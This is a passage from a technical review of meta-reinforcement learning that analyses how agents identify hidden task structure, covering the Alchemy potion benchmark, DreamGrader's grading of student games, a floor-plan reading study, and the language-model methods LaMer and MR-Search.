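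The explore policy is also short-sighted, because it learns only from the next exploit episode. Norman and Clune compare this to exploring a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as searching one quarter of the plain. On the second day, the spiral walker has to cross old ground, while the other explorer can start on a new quarter. Both plans score the same if the policy learns only from the next day's benefit. Rewarding the explorer for all later exploit episodes might solve this.

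First-Explore switches from exploring to exploiting after the same number of episodes in every task. In Ray Maze, this rules out the best plan, which is to explore again only if the first goal was bad. An agent that explores once and then only exploits can earn at most 0.5 there, which is close to First-Explore's 0.47. Norman and Clune suggest training a classifier to decide when to stop exploring.

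The last limitation is that the explore policy ignores penalties, because First-Explore works by having that policy ignore its own rewards. A robot chef could damage the kitchen or hurt someone while trying out a recipe, and a negative reward for doing so would barely affect how it explored. Norman and Clune propose a separate safety penalty for the explore policy, but they warn in the original version of the paper that a very strong penalty might prevent it from learning to explore at all.

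## Alchemy: revealing the hidden structure to locate the failure

Norman and Clune looked for faults by replacing the explorer or the exploiter. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps the agent's design and changes how much information the agent gets about the task. The agent plays a game, built at DeepMind, in which it uses potions to make stones more valuable.

### Stones, potions and a hidden chemistry

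Each episode starts with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each shows its current value (−3, −1, 1 or 15). Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The agent earns a stone's value by dropping the stone in the cauldron.

The effect of each potion depends on a hidden set of rules called the chemistry. The same chemistry applies for ten episodes, with new stones and potions in each, and then the game draws another. Those ten episodes form one trial. (Wang and colleagues swap the two words, calling the series an episode and its parts trials.)

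Alchemy scores an agent on its cumulative return over all ten episodes, with no unscored episode for exploration. An agent can experiment in the first episode and benefit in the other nine, and it loses little reward by experimenting because leftover potions are worth nothing. An agent that dips stones at random earns about half the best possible score, so the reward doesn't discourage trying potions the way it discouraged stepping on new squares in the treasure rooms.

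The eight possible stones in a chemistry correspond to the corners of a cube. One corner is worth 15, its three neighbours are worth 1, the next three are worth −1 and the corner opposite the best is worth −3. Each potion colour moves a stone in one direction along the cube's edges. The six colours come in three fixed pairs with opposite effects; for example, green always reverses red's effect. Some chemistries lack certain edges, so the agent may have to make a stone worse before improving it.

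There are 167,424 possible chemistries. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) factors this number into 109 patterns of edges, 48 ways to assign the potions' effects and 32 ways to assign the stones' appearances. If an agent knows about the pairs and no edges are missing, seeing one potion work reduces the 48 assignments to eight, seeing a second from another pair leaves two, and seeing a third from the last pair leaves one. An agent that didn't know about the pairs would have to consider 720 assignments and see five colours work. Training should teach the agent rules like the pairing, which are the same in every chemistry, so that it can identify each new chemistry quickly.

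Wang and colleagues made two versions of the game. In the 3D version, the agent sees small camera images, moves around a table and picks up objects, with 60 seconds per episode. In the symbolic version, it receives a list of numbers describing the stones and potions. At each of 20 steps, it chooses a stone and a container to put it in, or does nothing.

### The reference agents

Wang and colleagues wrote three programs to compare with the trained agents:

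- **The oracle** knows the chemistry and searches for the best sequence of actions. Its score is an estimate of V\*.
- **The ideal observer** knows the general rules but not the chemistry. It keeps track of every chemistry that fits what it has seen and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward for the current episode.
- **The random heuristic** dips a random stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15, then moves on to another. When the potions run out, it deposits any stones with a positive value. It remembers nothing about what the potions do.

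The two agents, V-MPO and IMPALA, are named after the algorithms used to train them. V-MPO used a transformer and IMPALA used a recurrent network, so both could in principle remember earlier episodes. In the 3D version, neither agent could score above zero unless it was first trained on a single fixed chemistry with extra rewards for using potions. The table gives average scores over 1,000 test trials, with standard errors of about 1.5.

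| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO, 3D version | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scores 4.1 points less than the oracle, so an agent need lose only about 1.4% of its score by having to identify the chemistry. Nearly all of an identification gap in Alchemy is therefore avoidable. The ideal observer might not be quite optimal, because it doesn't plan beyond the current episode, but Wang and colleagues expect longer planning to add little, since one episode usually rules out most chemistries.

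V-MPO covered only about 7% of the distance from the random heuristic to the ideal observer, and IMPALA did worse than the heuristic. Wang and colleagues ran their further tests only on V-MPO.

### Removing the visual and motor difficulty

V-MPO might have failed because it couldn't interpret the images or carry out long sequences of movements. The symbolic version removes both difficulties, but V-MPO scored about the same there (155.4, compared to 156.2 with images).

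V-MPO's behaviour was also close to random dipping. It used more potions than the ideal observer in the first episode. By the tenth, the ideal observer was using fewer potions than at the start because it no longer needed to experiment, but V-MPO was not.

Wang and colleagues then calculated which chemistries the ideal observer would still have considered possible after seeing the results of V-MPO's actions. Few remained, so V-MPO's random dips had revealed the chemistry, but V-MPO didn't use the information.

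In DREAM's experiments, by contrast, E-RL² and IMPORT often ended the exploration episode before they had learned anything. To identify a task, an agent must both gather evidence and interpret it. V-MPO gathered enough evidence, so more exploration would not have helped it much.

V-MPO also seems not to have learned that potions come in opposite pairs, though this was true in every training trial. Wang and colleagues compared its choices with those of two simulated players, one with this rule built in and one without it. V-MPO's choices were more like those of the player without it.

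### Telling the agent the chemistry

Wang and colleagues next trained V-MPO on the symbolic version with one of two extra inputs. They report the scores in a bar chart and describe them in words, but give no exact values.

The first extra input was a full description of the current chemistry. With this, V-MPO's score was very close to the ideal observer's. The second was the ideal observer's belief state, a record of which chemistries are still possible given what the agent has seen. V-MPO scored slightly lower with this input than with the full description, but much higher than with neither input.

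The belief state is the more revealing test because the agent still has to try potions to narrow down the possibilities, whereas an agent that knows the chemistry has nothing to find out. An agent with the belief state doesn't have to remember the results or reason about them. Given this input, V-MPO did well, used fewer potions in later episodes and now behaved like the player that knew about the pairs. It could therefore gather evidence and act on conclusions, but it couldn't draw those conclusions from its own history.

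Wang and colleagues infer that V-MPO had learned the mechanics of the game but failed to identify its hidden structure. Their evidence supports this as a description of where performance breaks down, but the informed score, obtained with the full description, comes from a separately trained agent. The original V-MPO agent was never given a chemistry, so it may never have learned how to use one. The test therefore shows that V-MPO can learn execution when it has the necessary information, but not that the failing agent had already learned it. Testing a single policy with and without task IDs, as was done for IMPORT, could show that.

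### Two obstacles in the 3D version

Giving V-MPO the chemistry also raised its score in the 3D version, but by less. This could have been because the agent had to perform much longer sequences of actions, or because it couldn't connect the chemistry with the stones and potions in the images. To find out which, Wang and colleagues gave the 3D agent the symbolic description of the objects as well as the images.

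| What the 3D agent receives | Chemistry hidden | Chemistry or belief state given |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | Close to the random heuristic | Higher, but well below the ideal observer |
| Images and symbolic description | Close to the random heuristic | Approaching the ideal observer |

The agent's problem was relating the chemistry to the images. Long action sequences can't have been the main obstacle, because in the bottom right condition the agent still had to move around and handle objects.

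Testing one change at a time would have been misleading here. The symbolic description made a large difference when the agent knew the chemistry but none when the chemistry was hidden, so testing it only with hidden chemistry could have suggested that vision wasn't a problem. Similarly, poor execution makes the identification gap look smaller with images alone than in the symbolic version, even though the agent's ordinary score is the same in both.

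### Adding prediction tasks

For the third manipulation, Wang and colleagues gave the network extra tasks during training. In one set, it had to predict how many stones had each visible feature and how many potions had each colour. In another, it had to predict the chemistry. These tasks changed how the network learned, but gave it no hidden information at test time.

The counting tasks had a large effect. In the symbolic version, they alone brought V-MPO's score close to the ideal observer's. This was the only case in the paper where an agent did well without privileged information at test. In the 3D version, they also helped on their own, but the highest scores came from combining them with information about the chemistry.

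Predicting the chemistry helped less than counting did, with slower training and more variation between runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting the chemistry may be about as difficult as playing well. They also mention DREAM and doubt whether methods based on predicting a task ID would work on tasks with this kind of structure, but they didn't test this. Unlike DREAM's, their prediction task doesn't reward the agent for seeking out evidence.

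The counting result complicates the diagnosis. The number of red potions doesn't reveal what red potions do, and the symbolic agent already receives the colour of every potion. Counting potions therefore gave the agent no new information, yet it allowed the agent to learn identification from reward. This suggests that V-MPO couldn't relate the results of its dips to one another because it lacked a useful internal representation of the objects. Giving the agent the chemistry would hide this weakness, because the agent would no longer need to compare past results.

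### Choosing a colour instead of a bottle

*How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) found a more specific cause. In the original symbolic version, the agent chooses potions by position. Potion 2 might be pink in one episode and orange in the next, so the same action can have different effects even though the chemistry hasn't changed. The agent has to learn to look up the colour at each position before it can apply what it knows about colours.

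They changed the actions so that the agent chooses a colour and the program picks a bottle of that colour. They also added the number of potions of each colour to the input, one of the things V-MPO had to predict in the counting tasks. Their agent combined a recurrent network with a memory that stored the result of each dip. The agent was much smaller than V-MPO, and they trained it on a single graphics processor.

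| Input | Actions | Memory entries | Score | Score with memory left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | New | 272.9 | 168.9 |
| Original | New | New | 243.8 | 171.6 |
| Original | Original | New | 156.3 | 156.7 |
| Original | Original | Original | 158.9 | 153.4 |

With all three changes, the agent scored within 12 points of the ideal observer without being told the chemistry. Returning to the original actions lowered its score by 87 points, to about V-MPO's level. The agent could learn to identify a chemistry once its actions referred to colours, but a reader who saw only the lower score might conclude that it couldn't.

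The last column shows how much each agent relied on stored evidence. AlKhamissi and colleagues retested the same trained agents without saving anything to the memory. The best agent lost 104 points, while the agents with the original actions lost almost nothing, so they can't have been using the memory much. Some of the best agent's loss may have come from the unfamiliar condition of a memory that stayed empty throughout the trial.

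Penalties helped these agents during training. They lost 0.2 points for using a potion that had no effect, and 1 point for choosing an unavailable object or applying the same colour to one stone twice in a row. Without the penalties, the best agent's score dropped to 236.1, still far above V-MPO's. AlKhamissi and colleagues think the drop suggests that the agent also needs to explore more widely during training.

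Despite its high score, the agent hadn't learned all the general rules. It still wasted potions whose effects it could have worked out from their opposites. It scored 309.9 in chemistries with no missing edges, close to the ideal observer's 313.3, so most of its remaining shortfall came from chemistries with missing edges.

### When planning limits the score

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023), in *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, separated learning about the chemistry from deciding what to do. They trained a transformer on a million trials of random actions to predict the result of each action from the history of the trial, whereas V-MPO had trained on a billion trials. Because the transformer learned from prediction errors, it didn't need competent play to learn how to infer a chemistry, so the coupling problem didn't arise.

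At test time, a search program used the transformer's predictions to simulate possible actions before each real one. The score depended heavily on how much the program searched:

| Search steps before each action | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 |
| 500 | 161.8 |
| 1,250 | 207.1 |
| 2,500 | 220.5 |
| 5,000 | 229.5 |
| 10,000 | 251.5 |

The transformer was the same throughout, so the extra 172 points came from better planning. With only 100 search steps, the agent scored far below the random heuristic, although its model was good enough for a score of over 250. The comparison doesn't completely isolate execution, because the search program also decides which potions to try and so affects what the agent finds out. Planning is unlikely to have been V-MPO's main problem, since V-MPO played well once it knew the chemistry.

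*A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers, 2022), a longer preprint of the same work, also measures the model's inference directly, so the result doesn't depend on how well the agent plans. It reports the part of the prediction loss that comes from uncertainty about what a potion will do to a stone, which was 0.066 for the transformer and 0.11 when a recurrent network replaced it.

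Other researchers have adapted Alchemy to test a single part of identification. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) gives a transformer examples from one chemistry and tests whether it can predict the results of other dips. The transformer doesn't choose the examples, so this tests inference without exploration. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) tests exploration instead. An agent chooses which stones and potions to combine, and the researchers measure how well a model can predict new results from the ones the agent collected. In the version without noise, they can also use an exact Bayesian calculation as the predictor, so a poor score with that predictor can't be due to faulty inference.

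### Language models on Alchemy

*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024, since updated with models from 2025) tested language models on a text version of Alchemy. The models had no training on the game and had to learn from what happened during each trial. Given only basic instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did significantly better than the random heuristic, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o didn't.

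Sawyer and colleagues contrast this with the original trained agents, which they describe as no better than the heuristic. That slightly understates V-MPO's performance, which was about 10 points above the heuristic, a small difference but more than four standard errors.

They then made two changes. First, they added hints about the general rules, including the highest and lowest stone values and the pairs of potions. The hints supplied what Wang and colleagues had expected agents to learn in training, but the model still had to identify the current chemistry. Average scores rose sharply for every model except Gemini, which had done well without hints and improved slightly.

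The second change was to have the model write a summary after each episode and use it instead of the full record. A summary adds no new information, but average scores still rose for all four models. All except o4-mini did significantly better in the last five episodes than in the first, which none had done without summaries or hints. Like the counting tasks and the new action coding, the summaries may have helped by putting available information into a form the model could use.

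Improvement over a trial is an imperfect measure of identification. Gemini showed no significant improvement without help because it had already learned enough to do well during the first episode. A model can also identify the chemistry and still make basic mistakes. With the hints, Claude put at least one negative-value stone in the cauldron in 20–25% of episodes, which the random heuristic never does, although the game displays every stone's value.

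In another test, the chemistry changed without warning after ten episodes. With summaries and some of the hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered their earlier performance, while o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o did no better than the heuristic after the change. Without this help, Gemini and Claude also did badly. ChatGPT-4o had improved strongly before the change, so its later failure suggests that it had trouble giving up old conclusions, not just reaching them.

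Each condition had only ten trials, and newer models may do much better. Sawyer and colleagues also didn't run the most useful test from 2021, which gives the agent the current chemistry. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Pinon and colleagues didn't run it either, so none of these later agents has an informed score on Alchemy. For a language model, the test would only require adding a description of the chemistry to the prompt.

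## Grading student programs and reading floor plans

An Alchemy agent identifies the chemistry so that it can make valuable stones, but a teacher who plays a student's computer game to look for bugs only needs to identify them. Liu, Stephan and colleagues (2022), in *Giving Feedback on Interactive Student Programs with Meta-Exploration*, used DREAM's exploration objective to train agents to do this. *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* applied DREAM to an office building where a floor plan shows the way to the right room. Neither study is independent of DREAM's creators, since Evan Zheran Liu and Chelsea Finn co-wrote both, as well as the 2021 DREAM paper by Liu and colleagues.

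### A checklist of eight bugs

Bounce is an assignment on Code.org, a website that teaches programming. Students write a game in which the player moves a paddle left and right to knock a ball into a goal. In a correct program, the player scores when the ball enters the goal, the opponent scores when it hits the floor, and a new ball appears in either case. In a faulty program, the ball might bounce off the goal, or the paddle might move the wrong way. Simple automatic tests compare a program's output with the right output for each input, which is hard to specify for a game, so someone usually has to play it.

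Each student program is a task. The agent sees the positions of the paddle and balls and the speed of each ball, but not the code. After playing, it has to report which of eight errors the program contains. Liu and colleagues had 711,274 real submissions, trained the agent on 3,556 of them and tested it on a sample of the rest. Only 111,773 of the submissions are distinct, so unless the researchers removed duplicates, some test programs were probably identical to training programs.

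The correct answers, or labels, came from an automatic procedure in an earlier study, not from teachers. If one error makes another impossible to check, the second is labeled absent. For example, if no ball ever appears, nobody can find out what happens when a ball hits the paddle. An agent is therefore not penalized for missing a bug that no amount of play could reveal.

### Rewarding the explorer for evidence

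The full version of DREAM uses an encoder and an information bottleneck to learn which facts about a task matter. The new system, DreamGrader, needs neither because the checklist already contains exactly those facts. A classifier takes the record of play and outputs a probability for each label. As in DREAM, the explorer's reward at each step is the information gained, measured here as the increase in the log-probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.

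Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a bug in which the player gets no point for a goal. It occurs in 12% of training programs, so the classifier initially gives it a probability of 0.12. If the explorer hits the ball into the goal, no point appears, and the probability rises to 0.95, the reward is log(0.95/0.12), or about 2.07. If a point appears and the probability that the program lacks the bug rises from 0.88 to 0.99, the reward is about 0.12. The explorer gains from the first goal in either case, but a second earns nothing because the classifier has already determined whether the bug is present.

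In DREAM's terms, the classifier is an executor whose scored episode lasts one step. It outputs the labels and receives a point for each correct one. Its score measures identification directly, because there are no later steps in which a poor executor could fail to use the information.

The explorer and classifier still depend on each other somewhat, because the classifier can't learn to recognize a bug until the explorer triggers it, and the explorer gets little reward for triggering it until the classifier recognizes it. But the classifier learns from the correct label whenever random play reveals something about the bug, much as the decoder did in the one-step bandit. The researchers also collected 500 episodes before training the explorer, which gave the classifier a head start. They trained a separate explorer for each of the eight errors, and each explorer played one episode of up to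 100 steps.

### What the accuracy figures hide

Accuracy is the share of labels that a grader gets right. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the grader reports. The table gives averages over the eight errors.

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 95.8% | 95.0% | 91.1% |
| DreamGrader | 94.3% | 76.7% | 94.3% |
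| DreamGrader with a single explorer | 91.3% | 72.9% | 68.9% |
| "Direct max", equivalent to RL² | 84.8% | 36.3% | 37.8% |
| Earlier grading system, extended | 75.5% | 24.9% | 27.7% |

Every grader's accuracy looks high because most errors are rare. Judging from the other two columns, the average error seems to occur in roughly 12–17% of programs. A grader that never played and reported no errors would therefore be right about 83–88% of the time. That baseline is equivalent to the no-exploration return, and the agent trained like RL² is no more accurate. The agent had learned something, since about 36% of the errors it reported were real, compared with about 15% for random reports. However, its false alarms cancelled out the benefit.

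The abstract lists an improvement of 17.7% over the earlier system, but the accuracies in the table differ by 18.8 percentage points. This comparison is weak evidence about exploration, because the earlier system learned from eight hand-picked programs while DreamGrader learned from 3,556.

Direct max is a more useful comparison. It also explores and then classifies, but its explorer gets a reward at the end of the episode based on how many labels the classifier got right. Both methods use the correct labels in training, so DreamGrader's advantage can't come from access to them. This answers the objection about privileged information better than the 2021 experiments did, because E-RL² had no task IDs in those experiments.

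The two methods reward partial progress differently. Suppose a missed point raises the classifier's probability for the bug from 0.12 to 0.3. The classifier would still answer "absent", so the direct-max explorer would earn nothing extra, whereas DreamGrader's would earn about 0.92. DreamGrader's reward also arrives at the step that produced the evidence, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from avoiding the coupling problem and how much from faster feedback. Giving the explorer the whole change in log-probability at the end of the episode would help separate the two effects. It is also unclear whether direct max had one explorer or eight. If it had one, the fair comparison is with the single-explorer version of DreamGrader, which still found far more of the errors.

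### The human graders

Liu and colleagues recruited nine computer science students as volunteers, seven of whom had taught or assisted on a course. Each student assigned 48 labels across the same six programs. One label changes a student's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, so DreamGrader's shortfall of 1.5 points is less than one label per person. With so few programs, this is too little evidence to rank DreamGrader and the students on accuracy.

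DreamGrader and the volunteers differ more clearly in the types of mistake they made. Nearly a quarter of the errors DreamGrader reported didn't exist, compared with one in twenty for the volunteers, so a student who trusted DreamGrader would sometimes search for a bug that wasn't there. But DreamGrader missed slightly fewer real errors than the volunteers did.

DreamGrader matched the volunteers on five of the eight errors. It did worse on the other three, two of which involve the opponent's score rising when it shouldn't. It struggled with these two most often when several balls were in play, which made it hard to tell which event had changed the score. The volunteers could work this out, but they played each program for up to 40 episodes, while DreamGrader had one episode per error.

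A wrong label could mean that the explorer failed to produce clear evidence or that the classifier misread it. To find out which, people could fill in the checklist from recordings of the agent's play. If they got the labels right, the evidence was there and the classifier misread it. The paper reports no such test, although its visualizations show the explorers deliberately hitting the goal, hitting the wall and missing the ball.

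### When exploring takes skill

The researchers tested DreamGrader on unfamiliar behaviour by changing the speeds of the ball and paddle. They trained it on four speeds for each and held out the normal speed for testing. Accuracy was 89.0% when both speeds were new and 89.3% when both were familiar.

However, training on varied speeds did make a difference. Precision was only 40–46% in all these conditions, down from 76.7% in the main experiment, so more than half of the reported errors were false. A grader that reported no errors would have an accuracy not far below the 89% achieved here. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent can't reliably hit a fast ball into the goal. The agent has to score a goal to discover what happens after one. Scoring the agent on its labels removes the need for skill after exploration, but an agent that explores poorly will still do badly.

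The study also includes a small test on Breakout, a game in which the ball destroys bricks. The researchers had no student submissions, so they wrote 64 programs containing common errors and used half for training. The hardest error for people to check makes the ball stick to the side of the paddle, which the player can only trigger with careful timing. DreamGrader learned to trigger this error deliberately and graded 30 of the 32 test programs correctly. Liu's doctoral thesis, *Meta-reinforcement learning* (2023), reports a later trial in Stanford's introductory computer science course, where staff used DREAM to help grade Breakout. They graded 28% faster, saving about ten hours, with no loss of accuracy. The trial measured how useful the system is to human graders, which depends on more than how well it identifies bugs by itself.

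### An office where reading is optional

In the office study, the agent again has to act on what it finds. The main version is a two-dimensional building with 12 offices, whose colours change from task to task. After one free exploration episode, the agent has to enter the blue office. Doing so earns 1 and ends the episode, and the agent loses 0.1 at every step until then. A floor plan at a fixed place gives the blue office's location, either as a stylized map or in words, such as "the second office in the third row". The agent sees the words only as an image and starts with no knowledge of language.

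The agent can look in every office instead of reading the plan. That takes longer, but exploration isn't penalized, so both strategies allow the best possible return in the scored episode. An agent that ignores the plan may therefore still have identified the task.

DREAM learned to go to the plan, read it and then walk straight to the blue office, with near-optimal returns. The researchers inspected the trials that fell slightly short and traced the shortfall to execution. The agent had understood the plan but taken a roundabout route, for example by trying to open a door before reaching it. Each wasted step lowers the return by 0.1, so even small mistakes have a noticeable effect.

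The researchers trained three end-to-end agents (RL², VariBAD and IMPORT) on the version with maps, but none learned to read the maps. The agents looked in only some of the offices during exploration, so they often entered the wrong office afterwards and earned much lower returns. They gathered useful evidence but stopped too soon, whereas in the bus benchmark E-RL² and IMPORT ended the exploration episode immediately.

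This comparison has two weaknesses. All the methods used the default settings from the 2021 DREAM paper and weren't tuned further for the office. The researchers also gave DREAM's executor demonstrations of the shortest route to the blue office, which made execution easier to learn. The explorer received none, so the demonstrations don't explain how it learned to find the plan. The end-to-end agents use one policy for both exploration and execution, and it isn't clear whether they received any demonstrations.

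### Testing whether the agent had learned to read

Going straight to the right office after visiting the plan is already good evidence of reading, because the agent has no other way to know where the office is. But it might have memorized each image as a whole, without learning what any of the words mean. The researchers therefore tested DREAM on plans and layouts that it hadn't met in training:

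| What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Every description containing "3rd office in the 2nd row" | Returns similar to those on familiar descriptions |
| Descriptions with two linked directions, after training on none, one and three | Right office about 37% of the time; right or neighbouring office 80% |
| Written plans in a building with twice the distance between offices | Right office nearly 100% of the time |
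| Maps in ten unfamiliar artistic styles | Read and used successfully |

In the second test, a description might place the goal above the office to the left of another office. A random choice among the 12 offices would be right about 8% of the time, so 37% is well above chance but far from reliable. The frequent near misses suggest that the agent followed some of the directions and lost track of others. Its distance from the correct office gives a better idea of what it had understood than the return, which would have shown only that it did worse.

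In the third test, the agent already knew the larger building from training there with maps. It had never seen a written plan there, so it had to apply words it had learned in another building.

The researchers also examined the network's internal representation of the written plan. They froze it, then trained a small additional network, called a probe, to recover the words from it. They measured success by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the probe is choosing between. The perplexity was 1.1 with the trained agent's representation and 4.65 with that of an untrained network of the same design. On the usual definition, the probe gave the correct word a typical probability of about 91% in the first case and 22% in the second. The agent therefore probably did not rely only on a crude cue such as the length of the description.

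A probe shows that the words are present in the representation, but not that the policy uses them. Replacing the plan with a false one would test more directly whether reading causes the agent's success. An agent that relies on the plan would go to the office the false plan names, even though the blue office is elsewhere. The study doesn't include this test.

### An explorer that succeeds only on training tasks

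DREAM learned to read the floor plan when it had ten or more training tasks. With only five, it looked in a few offices instead, because that was enough to tell the five buildings apart. This strategy failed in new buildings, where those few offices might not include the blue one.

On the training tasks, this explorer would have had an excellent label score because it identified the building, and an excellent return because the executor used the result. The failure appears only on new tasks, where a score based on task IDs isn't available. DreamGrader avoids the problem because its labels mean the same thing for every program, including those the agent has never played.

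### What the two studies add to the 2021 benchmarks

Bounce shows that DREAM's exploration objective works on tasks that DREAM's creators didn't design. The variation in Bounce comes from students' mistakes, whereas the 2021 benchmarks contain at most 576 tasks, all built to reward a particular kind of exploration. The office environment was also purpose-built, but it tests new descriptions and layouts more thoroughly than the 2021 sign task, which had only three colours.

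Because of the shared authors, neither study shows how well the approach would work for other researchers. Both build on the original DREAM code, which in the office study includes the 2021 versions of the end-to-end agents, so a weakness in one of them could affect both sets of results. Most of the comparisons use three training runs per method. Bounce has three actions and a short list of numbers as input, and the office study uses simple descriptions in a single type of building. Success on these tasks doesn't show that DREAM could find faults in a large commercial program or learn ordinary written English.

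Both studies also need information about the training tasks, which is harder to obtain for DreamGrader. The office study needs only an arbitrary ID for each building, which a simulator can supply with no extra work. For DreamGrader, a person or another program must already have found the bugs in thousands of submissions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is feasible for a large online platform but could be prohibitive for a small class.

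## Agents trained end to end that do learn to explore

E-RL² and IMPORT failed to identify tasks when trained to explore using only reward, but they began training with no knowledge of their environments. Other end-to-end agents improve over repeated attempts at a new task. One is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), introduced in 2023, which Hoppmann and Scholz use as their main example of large-scale meta-RL. They attribute part of its ability to an automated curriculum, which chooses training tasks to suit the agent's current skill, and to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Grigsby and colleagues call such large projects rare exceptions in a field of mostly toy problems. A team of developers had to turn a commercial game engine into a source of training tasks for AdA.

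AdA is good evidence that end-to-end training can produce adaptation. It is weaker evidence about exploration because, as Norman and Clune observe, its training always maximizes the return of the current episode. An agent trained this way can use information from earlier episodes, but it gets no credit for giving up reward in one episode to learn something useful for the next. Some recent language-model agents are trained with objectives that do give credit for this.

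### LaMer: three attempts at the same task

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to make up to three attempts at each task. Their method, LaMer, restarts the task from the same initial state after a failure and ends the trial at the first success. Between attempts, LaMer prompts the model to work out what went wrong and write a better plan. The next attempt's prompt includes the record of the earlier attempts and these reflections. This text carries information from one attempt to the next, as RL²'s memory does, while the network's weights stay fixed throughout the trial.

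In training, an action in attempt n earns credit for the rest of that attempt and for later ones:

credit = remaining reward in attempt n + γ × return of attempt n+1 + γ² × return of attempt n+2

The discount between attempts, γ, is 0.6 by default, and a success gives a reward of 10. Without the discount within each attempt, an action in the first attempt receives a credit of 6 if the agent succeeds on the second attempt and 3.6 if it succeeds on the third. Reflections also receive credit for later success. As in RL², there is no separate reward for exploring and no free episode.

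Jiang and colleagues used four environments:

- **Sokoban:** push two boxes onto their targets on a 6 × 6 board that the agent can see in full.
- **MineSweeper:** open every safe cell on a 6 × 6 board with three hidden mines, using numbers that count the neighbouring mines.
- **Webshop:** find and buy a product that matches a description in a simulated online shop.
- **ALFWorld:** do household chores described in text, such as putting a mug on a desk, in a house that the agent has to search.

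The strongest comparison agent used GiGPO, an ordinary RL method that treats each attempt as independent. LaMer used the same optimizer, base model and number of attempts per training update, but took about twice as long to train because each trial's attempts have to run in order. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Environment | Agent | One | Two | Three |
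|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Untrained model | 6.8 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Untrained model | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Untrained model | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer succeeds less often than GiGPO on the first attempt but much more often by the last, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some early success to learn about the task. The trade is worthwhile even when later wins count for less. If a MineSweeper win counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, LaMer averages about 0.60 and GiGPO about 0.54.

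LaMer also did better than the ordinary RL agent on unfamiliar tasks. Neither agent had trained on ALFWorld chores that involve cooling an object or moving two objects. LaMer completed 81.0% of the cooling chores and 50.2% of the two-object chores, while the ordinary RL agent completed 58.1% and 36.0%.

### Identifying the task or just trying again?

An agent can solve more tasks within three attempts than within one even if it remembers nothing. If every MineSweeper board were equally hard and LaMer's attempts were independent, its first-attempt success rate of 44.1% would grow to 68.8% within two attempts and 82.5% within three. LaMer actually reached 66.4% and 74.4%, and its results in Sokoban and Webshop are also below the figures calculated this way.

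LaMer may still do more than retry. Some boards are harder than others, and an agent without memory gains less from retrying when its failures are concentrated on the hard ones. Depending on how difficulty varies, such an agent's final success rate could be anywhere from 44.1% to 82.5%. LaMer's rising success rate is therefore not enough to show whether it identifies the task or only retries.

GiGPO's success rate hardly rises with more attempts, but it is a poor control. After failing once on a MineSweeper board, it wins on the second attempt only about 6% of the time, compared with 40% for LaMer. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary RL makes an agent's play more repetitive, while LaMer keeps more of the base model's variety. More varied attempts would raise the success rate even if the agent ignored its memory.

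Giving the GiGPO agent a memory of its earlier attempts raised its final success rate from 55.1% to 60.4% on MineSweeper and from 44.1% to 47.9% on Sokoban, but lowered it slightly on Webshop. Access to a memory therefore explains only part of LaMer's lead, although the GiGPO agent had never been trained to use one.

LaMer's performance also depended on the form of its memory, even though a written reflection adds no facts that the raw record lacks. The version with only reflections solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards, compared with 69.5% for the version with only raw records. On Sokoban, the figures were 56.4% and 34.8%. Because each version was trained separately, the memory may have changed how well the agent learned to play, and not just what it knew about a particular board.

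The reflections are not always sound, either. In one printed MineSweeper example, the model recommends a cell because it isn't next to any open cell, then notes that the same cell borders one showing a 2. A cell shows a number only once it is open, so the two statements contradict each other.

In Sokoban, the agent has nothing to identify, because it sees the whole board and the prompt explains the rules. LaMer's success rate still rises by 13.5 percentage points between the first attempt and the third. That gain must come from better execution, either through retrying or through planning better after a mistake. The rise is larger on MineSweeper (30.3 points) and Webshop (21.3 points), where the agent has something to find out, but these environments differ from Sokoban in too many other ways to credit the extra gain to identification.

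The simplest direct test would be to erase the trained agent's memory between attempts and measure how much its second-attempt success falls. A second test could keep the memory but move the mines between attempts. This would mislead an agent that had learned where the mines were, but should make little difference to one that had only learned to play more carefully.

### MR-Search: answering without being told the result

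MR-Search, the method in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, largely avoids the retrying problem. It trains a language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each answer, it prompts the model to reflect, search for more information and answer again. At test time, the model gets no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only its last answer counts, so a lucky early guess doesn't help unless the model keeps it.

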